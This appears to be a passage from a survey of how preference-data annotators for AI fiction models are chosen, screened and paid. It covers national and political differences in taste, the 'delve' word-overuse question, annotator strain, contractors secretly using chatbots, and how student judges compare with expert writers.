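There is even less evidence on politics. The profiles in PRISM and DICES do not include political affiliation. Zhang and colleagues' two value dimensions correlate with common political divisions, and people in the same country disagreed along both. Annotators from one country might therefore split along political lines, but the survey did not compare supporters of different parties.

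### Differences over writing quality

None of these results shows that people in different countries prefer different kinds of prose. The imitation contest can't help answer this question either, because all its general readers were born in the United States or Britain. The annotator trait with the best-documented effect on judgments of writing is still expertise. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) contrasts earlier studies in which ordinary readers often preferred AI texts with separate studies in which expert judges favoured human ones.

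Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated how much various qualities matter in a model. They broadly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100, but agreed much less about a cluster of qualities that included creativity. Annotators may therefore differ over how much originality should count even when they agree about which text is more original.

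The language annotators read in also seems to affect how closely they agree. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), pairs of annotators rated generated stories from several countries for cultural relevance, fluency and coherence. Correlations between the two annotators' ratings ranged from 0.7 to 0.9 when the stories were in Indonesian, Chinese or Arabic. With English stories, the correlation fell as low as 0.2 for the Indonesian set and to 0.0 for fluency in the Egyptian set, though it stayed between 0.6 and 0.9 for the Chinese set.

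The paper offers two explanations. One annotator may like concise English while the other likes elaborate phrasing, and terms tied to a tradition may sound natural in their own language but awkward in English. Both are reasonable guesses, but each set had only two annotators, so one person with unusual taste could produce a correlation of zero. Researchers who want Egyptian readers' views of Egyptian stories should still hesitate before collecting them on English versions.

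Giving the same stories to readers in two countries could reveal national differences. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) did this in India and Nigeria, with one judgement from each country on every set of three stories. The annotators judged how similar the stories were, not how good they were. Any disagreement over one set could reflect individual rather than national differences, so national differences could emerge only across many sets. A version of this study with a question about quality and ten or more readers per country would fill much of the gap in the evidence.

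### Why a group says little about one person

An annotator's country doesn't reliably predict that person's choices, even when the average difference between countries is large enough to change a dataset. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, Americans chose the model's ordinary reply 26 percentage points more often than Indians did. In a pool with equal numbers of each, 48% of choices would go to that reply, so guessing "no" for everyone would be right 52% of the time. Someone who knew each person's country could guess "yes" for Americans and "no" for Indians, and would be right 63% of the time.

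Inferring what one person thinks from the average of their group is known as the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much group membership helps to predict individual labels. Their data came from 5,002 American annotators who had judged whether online comments were toxic. They built three models to predict each annotator's labels:

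1. The baseline had a separate component for every annotator, trained on that person's past labels.
2. Another model added components shared by people of the same gender, age band, education level or sexual orientation.
3. A control model had the same shared components, but the researchers had shuffled the annotators into random groups of the same sizes.

The model with real groups did not beat the one with random groups, which suggests that demographic traits carried no useful extra information. On an accuracy score where 100 is perfect, predictions for women scored 62.2 with the baseline, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. No difference for any trait was statistically significant.

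All three models had learned from at least some of each person's own labels, though, so the result shows only that demographics add nothing once some of a person's labels are known. They might still help predict the labels of someone new. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested that case too, in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had judged the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment of texts. Then they trained a language model to predict each label from the text alone or from the text plus the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), identification number, or both.

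Demographic details slightly improved the model's predictions for annotators whose other labels were in the training data, and identification numbers improved them much more. Neither gave more than a negligible gain for new annotators. The small gain from demographic details came mainly from annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the data. A description such as "a Hispanic woman of 40 to 44 with a college degree" identified one of these annotators, so the model learned that person's habits instead of anything about the group.

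Both studies used only American annotators, so neither shows how well country predicts labels. A model's failure to learn a pattern is also weaker evidence than directly finding that no pattern exists. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers have found demographics more useful than identification numbers, and that traits may matter more when a text concerns the annotator's own group, as when gay annotators judge homophobic comments. They also cite a study of sexist language in which annotators' attitudes to the subject mattered more than their demographics. For fiction, the equivalent might be asking annotators what they read and enjoy, which seems at least as promising as asking their age.

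The mix of annotators still matters. A reward model learns from totals, and a difference between groups that is too small to predict one person's vote can still shift the total of a hundred thousand votes. But because such a difference doesn't predict individual votes, one annotator from Brazil cannot show how Brazilians in general judge a text. A project that wants to know how readers in a country judge its stories needs many annotators from that country, preferably reading the same texts.

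### The case of "delve"

The best-known claim about annotators' origins is that they explain language models' notorious overuse of words such as "delve" and "intricate". Technology writers proposed that the words came from annotators in Africa, where companies often hire and where such words are supposedly more common in everyday English. Juzek and Ward (2025) tested part of this explanation in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*.

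Juzek and Ward first compared two versions of a small Llama model from 2024, one before and one after Meta had trained it to follow instructions and match human preferences. They had both versions continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The later version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. They consider preference training the most likely cause, but the two versions also differed in other training, so the comparison cannot confirm this.

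Next they tested whether people prefer texts that contain these words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts, each abstract about 105 words long. The abstracts in each pair were matched for content and length, but one had many of the favoured words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people through Prolific from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, about 90% of them from Africa. After they excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, 4,039 choices remained. Participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

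Juzek and Ward report this as a highly significant preference. But their main test treats every choice as independent, even though each person made up to 20 choices. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between items, but its reported significance test compares the 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. The figures they give imply an uncertainty range of about 49% to 55%, which includes 50%, or no preference. The effect may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

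Reinforcement learning could turn a preference too slight for any annotator to notice into a conspicuous habit in the model. A 52.4% share corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.10, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out how training can enlarge such a gap. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the favoured text by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of that penalty. With λ at 0.05, a gap of 0.10 makes the favoured text about seven times as likely, relative to the other, as it was before. The real effect depends on the training method and on everything else the reward model has learned.

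The regional explanation remains a conjecture. Juzek and Ward recruited no comparison group in the United States or Britain, so they could not show that their participants liked these words more than other readers would. They also removed texts containing the 21 most notorious words, including "delve", because readers had begun to react against them. Readers may also have begun to react against "nuanced", since the word-heavy version won only 46.6% of the time in pairs where it contained that word. Juzek and Ward also report that follow-up research had not confirmed that the overused words are more common in the annotators' dialects.

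Researchers describe other explanations for models' overused words that fit as well as the regional one. Annotators tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed, so models may have sped up a change between generations. Or people from any country who skim unfamiliar text for pay may treat certain words as a sign of quality. To separate these explanations, researchers could show the same pairs of texts to younger and older readers in, say, Nigeria and the United States, and vary how much time they have. If Nigerians and Americans of the same age made similar choices under the same conditions, the regional explanation would be much less convincing.

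### Annotators' state of mind

Annotators' judgments may also depend on their level of strain, which changes from hour to hour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators under sustained strain, for instance after reading many accounts of violence or self-harm, begin to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. A model trained on these annotators' labels would then learn to write that way, especially to users in distress.

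The arithmetic is similar to that for the two groups, except that the same person can belong to either group on different days. If 20% of judgements come from people under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting reply by 15 percentage points, that reply's overall share rises by 3 points. A pair that would have split evenly splits 53 to 47, a log-odds gap of 0.12. Hiring more people under the same conditions does not remove the shift.

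Shared conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within each cluster, provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. All these numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured the strain, its effect or the correlation among people who compare model outputs.

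Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the proposal as an untested hypothesis. Their evidence of psychological harm comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see disturbing material for long periods. They have no direct evidence that people who rank chatbot replies suffer the same harm, or that strain changes their choices. Their most direct prediction is that an annotator's preference for validating replies grows with exposure to distressing content, but testing it requires records that companies keep private. If annotators' choices stayed stable over a long session, after accounting for the topic of the prompts, that would count against the hypothesis. A fiction project whose annotators read dark stories for hours could run this check on its own data if it recorded the time of each judgement and an anonymous identifier for each annotator.

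## Recruiting and screening crowd workers, contractors and professional writers

Once a project knows whose taste it wants to record, it has to find those people, check that they read carefully and give them reasons to stay. Most projects recruit crowd workers, contractors or professional writers, and some hire students. Two early studies show that a screening test may select people who share the researchers' taste, and that paid strangers may not read closely enough to judge a story.

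### How OpenAI chose 40 contractors

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on human preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they hired about 40 contractors for it through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data company. Nearly half of the prompts used for the reward model asked for new text, which could mean a short story. Candidates completed four tasks:

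1. They marked which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to cause strong negative feelings. The researchers compared these marks with their own.
2. They ranked several model responses to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. They wrote responses to a few sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
4. They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The team asked this because, for legal reasons, it could not select contractors by demographic traits.

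The researchers used their judgement to choose contractors from the anonymised results, with soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on the first two tasks and an average grade of 6 on the third. They then trained the new team, wrote instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Nineteen contractors later answered a survey. The largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%), and respondents generally thought the pay was fair.

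Only the second task tested judgement of quality, and candidates did well on it if they ranked responses as the researchers did. In a story project, such a test would tend to remove people like the third annotator in the invented example, who preferred the warmer story. The cut-off was also demanding, given that researchers in an earlier project on summaries agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

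Luck also affects who passes a short test. Suppose the test has 20 comparisons and a pass mark of 15. A candidate who agrees with the researchers 70% of the time in the long run has a 42% chance of passing, and one who agrees 80% of the time has a 20% chance of failing.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a comparison group from the same suppliers without using the screening test. Members of this group agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened team, so there is no sign that screening made judgements more consistent. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about equally often. The model had evidently learned preferences that other contractors from the same suppliers shared, but novelists or poetry readers might not share them.

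### Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers

Projects post short tasks on crowd platforms such as Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and anyone who meets the conditions, which usually concern a worker's record, can take them. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021) required at least 10,000 approved tasks, an approval rate above 98% and a location in the United States or Britain. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) accepted only workers with Amazon's "Master" status to rate stories, and asked them to tick a box to confirm they were native English speakers. A good record shows that earlier clients accepted someone's work, but that work may have had nothing to do with fiction.

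*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers on generating stories, poems and similar text, and found that the vast majority left out crucial details of their Mechanical Turk tasks. It also compared crowd workers with English teachers. When rating human-written and model-written stories in separate batches, the teachers clearly preferred the human-written ones, but the workers' scores showed no such preference.

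*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) had three teachers rate 200 human stories and 200 by GPT-2, a 2019 model, mixed together in random order. They too favoured the human stories, and the preference was clear on every quality except grammar.

Models of that period often wrote incoherent stories, so the workers' failure is hard to explain as a matter of taste. (The general readers who liked GPT-4o's imitations of famous authors are a different case, because those passages were fluent.) Some workers probably skimmed. Others may have graded relative to the batch, giving the best of 200 weak stories a high mark. Preference pairs avoid the second problem because the same reader compares both texts, but they don't prevent skimming.

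*STORIUM* (2020), a study built around an online storytelling platform, found direct evidence of skimming. Its crowd workers had approval rates of 99%, yet agreed very little about the stories, even about fluency. Amazon's timer recorded an average of ten minutes per task, enough to read everything, but a closer look at completion times indicated that most workers had not read the earlier part of the story. The platform's own users were better judges, and they gave their opinions for free because they cared about the stories.

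A reading test alone doesn't ensure that workers agree. In *The Next Chapter* (2023), a study of machine storytelling, the researchers invited back only workers who had passed a test on English stories, but those workers still disagreed widely. The workers had seen just two worked examples, and there was no experienced annotator to set a standard. The researchers recommended hiring professional authors or English teachers.

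Better models have made careless reading harder to detect. In 2021, a researcher who saw a high score on an incoherent story could suspect the annotator of carelessness. When an annotator chooses between two fluent stories, a careless vote looks the same as an unusual preference.

### Contractors in 2026

AI companies now recruit contractors on a far larger scale than in 2022. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that hundreds of people read real ChatGPT conversations for one OpenAI project. They pick a task from a dashboard, read the user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and criticise several responses. Projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document described in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026).

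Agencies such as Mercor and Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI, supply many of these workers. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a former freelance reporter it calls Katya. An advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more led her to a Mercor page for an on-camera interview with an AI called Melvin. She found this suspicious and closed the page. A few weeks later, still out of work, she was invited to apply to Mercor and did the interview, in which Melvin asked about her CV. After a few more weeks, Mercor offered her work on condition that she sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software.

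Katya joined several hundred people who were writing sample prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria for a good answer. Managers did not tell her the project's purpose or whose model it was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled. The next offer came 45 minutes before the introductory meeting, which was on a Sunday evening, and she accepted it and worked until she had to sleep.

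Recruiters now target writers in particular. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes reporters who came to Outlier through LinkedIn, friends or a university's job portal. One earned about $35 an hour, while another's projects mostly paid $17 to $20. One reporter ran out of projects for a time and had to find a second part-time job.

Two of the four freelance journalists in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* worked for Meta and xAI and earned more than they had from journalism, although xAI did not renew its contract after six months. The other two, one paid by the hour at a start-up and one by the task through an agency, usually earned less. The one paid by the task found competing for assignments exhausting and stopped taking them.

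This instability also affects the data. If an agency closes a project and later staffs its successor with different people, the mix of tastes can change halfway through a dataset, and the developer may mistake that for a change in the model. Annotators who don't know a project's purpose also can't picture the reader they are supposed to represent. Under one Project Lily guide, writing should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". That standard suits chatbot advice, but a contractor who applied it to fiction might mark down a cold or unreliable narrator.

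### Annotators who secretly use AI

Cox reported on 22 September 2026 that agencies had dismissed several people working on OpenAI's models for using AI to do the job. The evidence comes from internal documents and a few anonymous contractors, and there is no count of dismissals. One contractor described seeing AI use "all the time" and called it the quickest way to lose the work. Another admitted using AI and shared an apparent termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor confirmed that it removes anyone it catches doing this.

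For preference data, copied AI judgements do more damage than ordinary carelessness because they are all biased in the same direction. Suppose honest readers prefer story A to story B 60% of the time, but a popular chatbot always picks B, which is smoother. The table shows the effect of 30% of annotators no longer judging honestly, with score gaps calculated using the Bradley–Terry formula.

| What the 30% do | Votes for A | Score gap (A minus B) |
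|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly, like the rest | 60% | +0.41 |
| Choose at random | 57% | +0.28 |
| Choose the story they think is worse | 54% | +0.16 |
| Copy the chatbot | 42% | −0.32 |

Random votes and even sabotage leave A ahead. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox about choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst response. Copying the chatbot, however, reverses the result, and the reward model learns the chatbot's preferences from labels that the developer believes are human. People who consult the same chatbot also agree with one another, so a search for unusual voters can miss them and, if enough people cheat, flag the honest readers instead.

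The example is extreme, but chatbots often disagree with expert readers. In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), professional screenwriters chose the better story in each of 500 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same choice in 60% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 62%. An annotator who secretly copied either model would have contradicted the screenwriters on about four pairs in ten. Newer models may come closer, but a project that pays for human judgement needs to measure whether they do, and it can't if some of its labels were copied from a model.

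OpenAI's projects rely on human reviewers to catch cheats. Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI (such as too many dashes) and work that arrives suspiciously fast. They must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and they may not use detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable. They also may not explain their suspicions, so that cheats don't learn what to hide. As a result, a writer who simply likes dashes and is wrongly accused has nothing specific to answer.

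There is little evidence on which checks work best, but the nature of the cheating suggests some:

- **Reading time for each story.** This catches people who vote before they could have finished. It won't catch a patient cheat, and a platform's overall timer can mislead, as in *STORIUM*.
- **Written reasons.** A bare vote for A leaves a reviewer nothing to examine. A chatbot can write reasons too, so they help mainly when a reviewer later asks about them.
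- **Comparison with chatbots' votes.** A project can run its pairs through the main chatbots and see whether anyone's choices match one of them unusually well. A close match justifies a conversation but not a dismissal, since general readers often do like AI prose.
- **A short call.** Someone who has read two stories can usually discuss them without preparation.

Paying by the hour instead of by the task would also weaken the incentive to rush. The kind of monitoring software Mercor requires can miss an annotator who uses a chatbot on a phone.

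### Professional writers

Projects usually choose professional writers by their training or publications and approach them directly. Li and colleagues at Alibaba had screenwriters label over 4,000 pairs of stories to train a reward model and 500 pairs to test it. The screenwriters also explained their choices for the test pairs. Because expert labels were expensive, the team added training pairs for which several language models chose the same story regardless of which was shown first.

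A model trained this way, which writes out its reasoning before choosing, matched the screenwriters on 68.3% of the test pairs, compared with 54.1% for an ordinary reward model. An appendix attributes the training preferences to language models, so it is unclear how much the screenwriters' training labels contributed to the 68.3%.

Pay varies enormously, and not only with expertise:

| Annotators and task | Pay | Source |
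|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers comparing sentences | $0.02 per comparison, about $9 an hour | *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* |
| Mechanical Turk workers rating stories | $2 per task | *Locally Typical Sampling* |
| Prolific readers comparing passages | About $15 an hour | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
| English teachers rating stories | $140 per 200 stories | *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* |
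| Journalists on Outlier | $17 to $35 an hour | Nieman Lab |
| Graduate-trained writers comparing passages | $75 per ten comparisons | Chakrabarty and colleagues |

The $0.02 rate was based on eight seconds per comparison. Two 450-word passages take nearly four minutes to read, so workers would earn about 32 cents an hour at that rate and would almost certainly skim. At the graduate-trained writers' rate, a 500-pair test set would cost $3,750 with one judge per pair and $11,250 with three. Agencies charge more for some professions. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour and higher, and Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) mentions hundreds of dollars an hour for some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors. Neither gives such a figure for novelists or poets.

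Besides budget, the difficulty of paying people abroad can limit an expert pool. Tax forms, contractor rules and payment systems differ between countries, so a small team with no easy way to pay a poet in Lagos or Hanoi may hire only at home. This is a practical observation, and how often it happens is unknown. An agency or marketplace that already pays people in the country can solve the problem, as OpenAI's suppliers presumably did for its Filipino and Bangladeshi contractors. A project that can't do this should name its experts' country when describing them, for example as American screenwriters, since their country may matter as much as their profession.

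Many writers also don't want to help. In 2022 Google invited 13 professional authors to each write a story over eight weeks with Wordcraft, a text editor built on its LaMDA language model. They signed strict nondisclosure agreements, and Google's *Wordcraft Writers Workshop* later published their stories under their names.

Engadget's *Authors face backlash for participation in 2022 Google AI study* reports that social media users circulated lists of the 13 participants and threatened to boycott their books after another author posted a link to the project in August 2026. Much of the anger was about companies training models on copyrighted books without permission to compete with the people who wrote them. One participant, Eugenia Triantafyllou, replied that she had not known about the copyrighted material and would never join such a study today. Another said that Google had not explained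 how the technology worked.

The 13 authors tested a tool rather than labelling data, but annotators face a similar risk to their reputations, and the harm can come years later. Some writers do accept the work, including the journalists on Outlier and the 28 graduate-trained writers in the imitation contest. They may need the money more than those who refuse, have less of a reputation to lose or feel friendlier towards AI. It is unknown whether they also have different taste in fiction, so a project should record how many writers it approached and how many refused.

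A project can make writers less likely to refuse the work by telling them at the start who owns the model, what the labels will train and whether the project will publish their names. Anonymity protects writers but prevents outsiders from checking their credentials, so the project should at least publish a general description of their experience.

### An example of a screening test

This invented test is for a project that needs attentive readers with varied tastes. It takes about an hour, and candidates get paid whether or not they pass.

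| Part | What the candidate does | What it is meant to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading check | Reads a 900-word story and answers three questions about events in the middle | Whether the candidate reads the whole text |
| Obvious faults | Compares four pairs in which one story is off the topic, repeats itself or stops mid-sentence | Attention, and understanding of the instructions |
| Open pairs | Compares six pairs of competent stories and explains each choice by pointing to a particular moment | Whether the candidate can connect a preference to the text |
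| Reversed pairs | Judges two of the open pairs again the next day, with the stories in the opposite order | Whether choices depend on position or change from day to day |
| Reading history | Lists recent favourites, and the genres and languages they read in | Which kinds of reader the pool contains |
| Conversation | Discusses one open pair on a ten-minute call, then compares two very short new stories aloud | Whether the judgements are the candidate's own |

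Candidates have to pass the reading check, spot the obvious faults and pass the conversation. Unlike OpenAI's ranking task, the test doesn't select for agreement with the researchers, because either choice is acceptable in the open pairs and only the reasons count. Two reversed pairs are too few to justify rejecting anyone, because a careful reader may change sides when two stories are close. The reading history helps to balance the pool but isn't a reason to reject anyone.

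At $15 an hour, testing 100 candidates would cost $1,500, plus about 17 hours of staff time if everyone gets a call. Calling only those who pass the earlier parts would reduce the staff time. Someone who passes honestly may still start using a chatbot after a month of repetitive work, so the project should repeat the call occasionally, using pairs the annotator has just judged.

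## Recruiting students

Universities have many people who read well, live near the researchers and charge less than professional writers. Some student annotators are volunteers from any subject who earn course credit, and others are paid students of literature or languages. Graduate students often serve as quasi-experts, meaning judges with some training in the field but no professional standing.

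### Volunteers for course credit

In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) recruited computer science undergraduates to compare language models adapted to Estonian. The students were taking an artificial intelligence course taught in Estonian, and 95% of the participants gave Estonian as their first language. Taking part was voluntary and earned extra credit. Ninety-nine students signed up and 74 finished.

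Each student read 24 pairs of conversations without knowing which models had produced them. For each pair, they marked which conversation was better on fluency, grammar, following instructions, and usefulness or correctness, and then gave an overall preference. They could also declare a tie. The study is useful as an example of how to run a student pool, but it doesn't show how students judge fiction, because the conversations covered planning, writing in a set format, mathematics and logic. The median student took 2 hours and 24 minutes, or six minutes per pair. At $15 an hour, the 74 students' work would have cost about $2,700.

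The researchers had divided 2,400 pairs into 100 batches of 24, one for each student. If no two students received the same batch, the 74 who finished covered 1,776 pairs, with only one judgment on each. Single judgments are enough to compare two models, because individual tastes average out over hundreds of pairs, but they are a weaker basis for training a reward model, which learns from the label on each pair. Getting three judgments on every pair would have required 300 students to finish, and about 400 to sign up if a quarter dropped out.

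### Paid students of English

For the story test in *StoryAlign*, Xia and colleagues hired English majors who already held a bachelor's degree. The students signed formal contracts. Annotation cost about $10,000, including the software platform, or just under $9 for each of the 1,133 finished items. Each item has a prompt and four stories.

The students ranked the stories from scratch in only a fifth of the items. For the rest, they checked an answer that the researchers had already supplied:

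| What the students received | Their task | If they were unsure | Finished items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four model-written stories that four language models had ranked very differently | Rank the stories | No special rule | 230 |
| Four model-written stories in an order that the language models largely agreed on | Confirm the order | The models' order stood | 394 |
| One human-written story and three by models | Confirm that the human story was best | The researchers dropped the item | 509 |

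Showing people an answer first can anchor them, so that their own answer stays close to it. Students who see four competent stories already ranked only have to decide whether the ranking is wrong, and it seldom looks plainly wrong. They would have to find a favourite themselves if the stories came in no particular order. The rule for unsure students adds to the effect by counting their doubt as agreement.

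Suppose students who haven't seen the models' ranking would disagree with the models' choice of winner on 30 of 100 items. If seeing the ranking persuades them to agree with the models on ten of these and leaves them undecided on another ten, the dataset records only ten disagreements. The models then appear to match human taste 90% of the time instead of 70%.

The items with a human story suggest something like this. Xia and colleagues started with 600 and dropped 91 because the students were unsure, which leaves exactly 509, so apparently no student judged a model's story the best of the four. But in the imitation contest, graduate-trained writers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. The texts were different, but the way the researchers asked the question probably explains the zero out of 600 better than the stories do.

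An automatic scoring method based on a language model also matched 94% of the labels when all four stories came from models, but only 54% when the label favoured a human story. The 94% may partly reflect easy items, since the language models had agreed on most of them. A high match would also be expected if students mostly approved the order they saw.

Checking the models' rankings took about 30% less time than ranking from scratch. To test whether seeing those rankings changes students' choices, a project could shuffle the stories in a random tenth of the items, give them to other students without any ranking, and compare the winners. It should also record "cannot decide" as a tie. Xia and colleagues used a more independent procedure in another experiment, where two annotators separately ranked 16 stories per prompt and a senior annotator settled their differences.

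### Graduate students as quasi-experts

In *Beyond New and Appropriate*, a review of research on creativity judges, Kaufman and Baer (2012) give a master's student in art as an example of a quasi-expert. By this standard, many "experts" in annotation studies are quasi-experts. The 28 writers in the imitation contest came from graduate writing programmes, and the expert in a German study described below was a PhD student.

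Quasi-experts can be a sensible choice, especially for tasks with no obvious experts. Kaufman and Baer cite a study in which psychology graduate students agreed closely about the creativity of photograph captions, and they suggest that any well-read person might be qualified to judge captions. A project that uses graduate students to judge stories should be more specific about their backgrounds, because psychology and fiction writing are different kinds of training. It should report what the students studied, for how long, and whether they had published or edited fiction, so that readers can judge how expert they were.

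### Students compared with crowd workers

In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had students, crowd workers, an expert and a language model label the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. They labelled sentiment rather than judging quality, and the guidelines determined the right label when, for example, a reviewer praised the soup. The results therefore show how carefully people followed instructions, not their taste.

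In the simpler task, annotators marked which of five topics, such as food or price, a sentence evaluated and whether the opinion was positive, negative, neutral or mixed. In the harder task, they also selected the exact words that named the thing under review. Three students and three crowd workers labelled each batch of 200 sentences. The researchers then trained several models on each group's labels and tested the models against labels that two experienced annotators had agreed on.

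| | Crowd workers | Students | Language model | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, simpler task | 79 | 63 | 97 | – |
| Agreement, harder task | 32 | 51 | 90 | – |
| Accuracy of a Llama model trained on the labels, simpler task | 85.6 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| Accuracy of a Llama model trained on the labels, harder task | 65.5 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 71.5 |

(All figures are F1 scores, on which 100 is perfect. The expert worked alone, so there is no agreement figure.)

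The students' low agreement on the simpler task came largely from two people who had misread the guidelines. When a sentence didn't mention a topic, they labelled the topic neutral instead of leaving it blank. Agreement fell to about 51 in two of the five batches. In the other three, it was between 82 and 85 for students and between 67 and 85 for crowd workers. After seeing the students' mistake, the researchers added a warning to the crowd workers' screens. The gap between the students' 63 and the crowd workers' 79 is therefore poor evidence that students are less careful.

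The mistake also did little harm to the trained models, probably because the final labels came from a majority vote, in which two students who understand the instructions outvote one who misreads them. A story project can't count on this protection, because misunderstandings are harder to recognise. A student who thinks "original" means "bizarre" looks the same in the data as one who enjoys bizarre stories, so the project would have to ask students to explain some of their early choices.

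On the harder task, the students were clearly better than the crowd workers. Crowd workers often selected phrases that were too long or incomplete, and all four kinds of model scored about four to six points higher when trained on the students' labels. The language model's very high agreement is less impressive because it was measured between five runs of the same model. Models trained on its labels did better than those trained on the students' labels in some cases and worse in others.

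The crowd workers finished each task within two days and cost about £828 in total. The students worked for course credit but needed several weeks. Students may suit a project that has complicated instructions and can wait, but a team that needs labels within a few days should probably hire crowd workers.

### How closely students match experts

Research on creativity has compared student judges with experts more directly. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008), which Cseh and Jeffries discuss, compared students with poets as judges of poetry. The 106 students received course credit for judging three-line science-fiction haiku, which other students had written in ten minutes each. All the judges sorted the poems into low, medium and high groups, then scored them from 1 to 6.

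Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, ran a similar comparison with 203 ten-minute stories, 106 students and ten experienced writers. The students' average ratings correlated at 0.71 with the writers' ratings of the stories, but only 0.22 with the poets' ratings of the poems.

The poem study also reports that students gave higher marks than poets did, averaging 4.5 against 3.1. That comparison is doubtful because the highest average student score for a poem is 6.88, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 6. If the students used a longer scale, the correlation is still sound.

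A project that collects preference pairs needs to know how often students would pick the same text as experts. The published correlations and consistency figures allow a rough estimate for pairs drawn at random, if ratings follow a bell curve:

| Students whose ratings are averaged | Story pairs on which they match the expert panel | Poem pairs on which they match the expert panel |
|---|---|---|
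| 1 | 58% | 52% |
| 3 | 62% | 54% |
| 10 | 68% | 55% |
| 106 | 75% | 57% |

Guessing would agree with the experts on 50% of pairs. The correlation of 0.71 applies to a panel that few projects could afford for every item, and three students would do much worse. Kaufman and colleagues use 0.90 as the standard for replacing experts when individual scores matter, which corresponds to agreeing with them on about 86% of pairs.

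Selecting students for their writing seems to help far more than adding students. In *Do Gifted Student Writers and Creative Writing Experts Rate Creativity the Same*, Kaufman, Gentile and Baer (2005) recruited eight high-school students from a New Jersey arts programme that accepted only 10% of its creative-writing applicants. The students rated 27 stories and 28 poems by 13- and 14-year-olds. Their average ratings correlated with those of 13 experts at 0.77 for stories and 0.78 for poems, which implies that the two groups would order about 78% of pairs the same way in either genre.

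The eight students agreed with the expert panel's professional writers slightly more than the panel's schoolteachers did. There were so few texts that the true correlations could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.9, and the larger studies used different texts. Still, a writing sample looks like a cheap and promising way to choose student annotators.

### Why stories and poems gave different results

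Kaufman and colleagues suggest that untrained students came closer to experts on stories because more people read fiction than poetry. The young writers' results fit this explanation, since these writers had experience of creative writing and did equally well in both genres. An older study in Kaufman and Baer's review also fits. In that study, five educated people who were not poets rated cinquains, a simple five-line form that American children learn at school, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with those of poets.

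Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Students surely know films at least as well as short stories, but in another study Kaufman and Baer describe, 129 college students rated 680 films, and their ratings correlated at only 0.43 with those of professional critics. Ratings by users of film websites, many of them enthusiasts, correlated at 0.72 with the critics' ratings.

The students shared a standard for poems, but it differed from the poets' standard. A panel of ten students had a consistency of 0.58 for poems and 0.53 for stories, so they agreed with one another at least as well about poems as about stories. (Cseh and Jeffries give 0.53 for the poems, but that figure matches the story study.)

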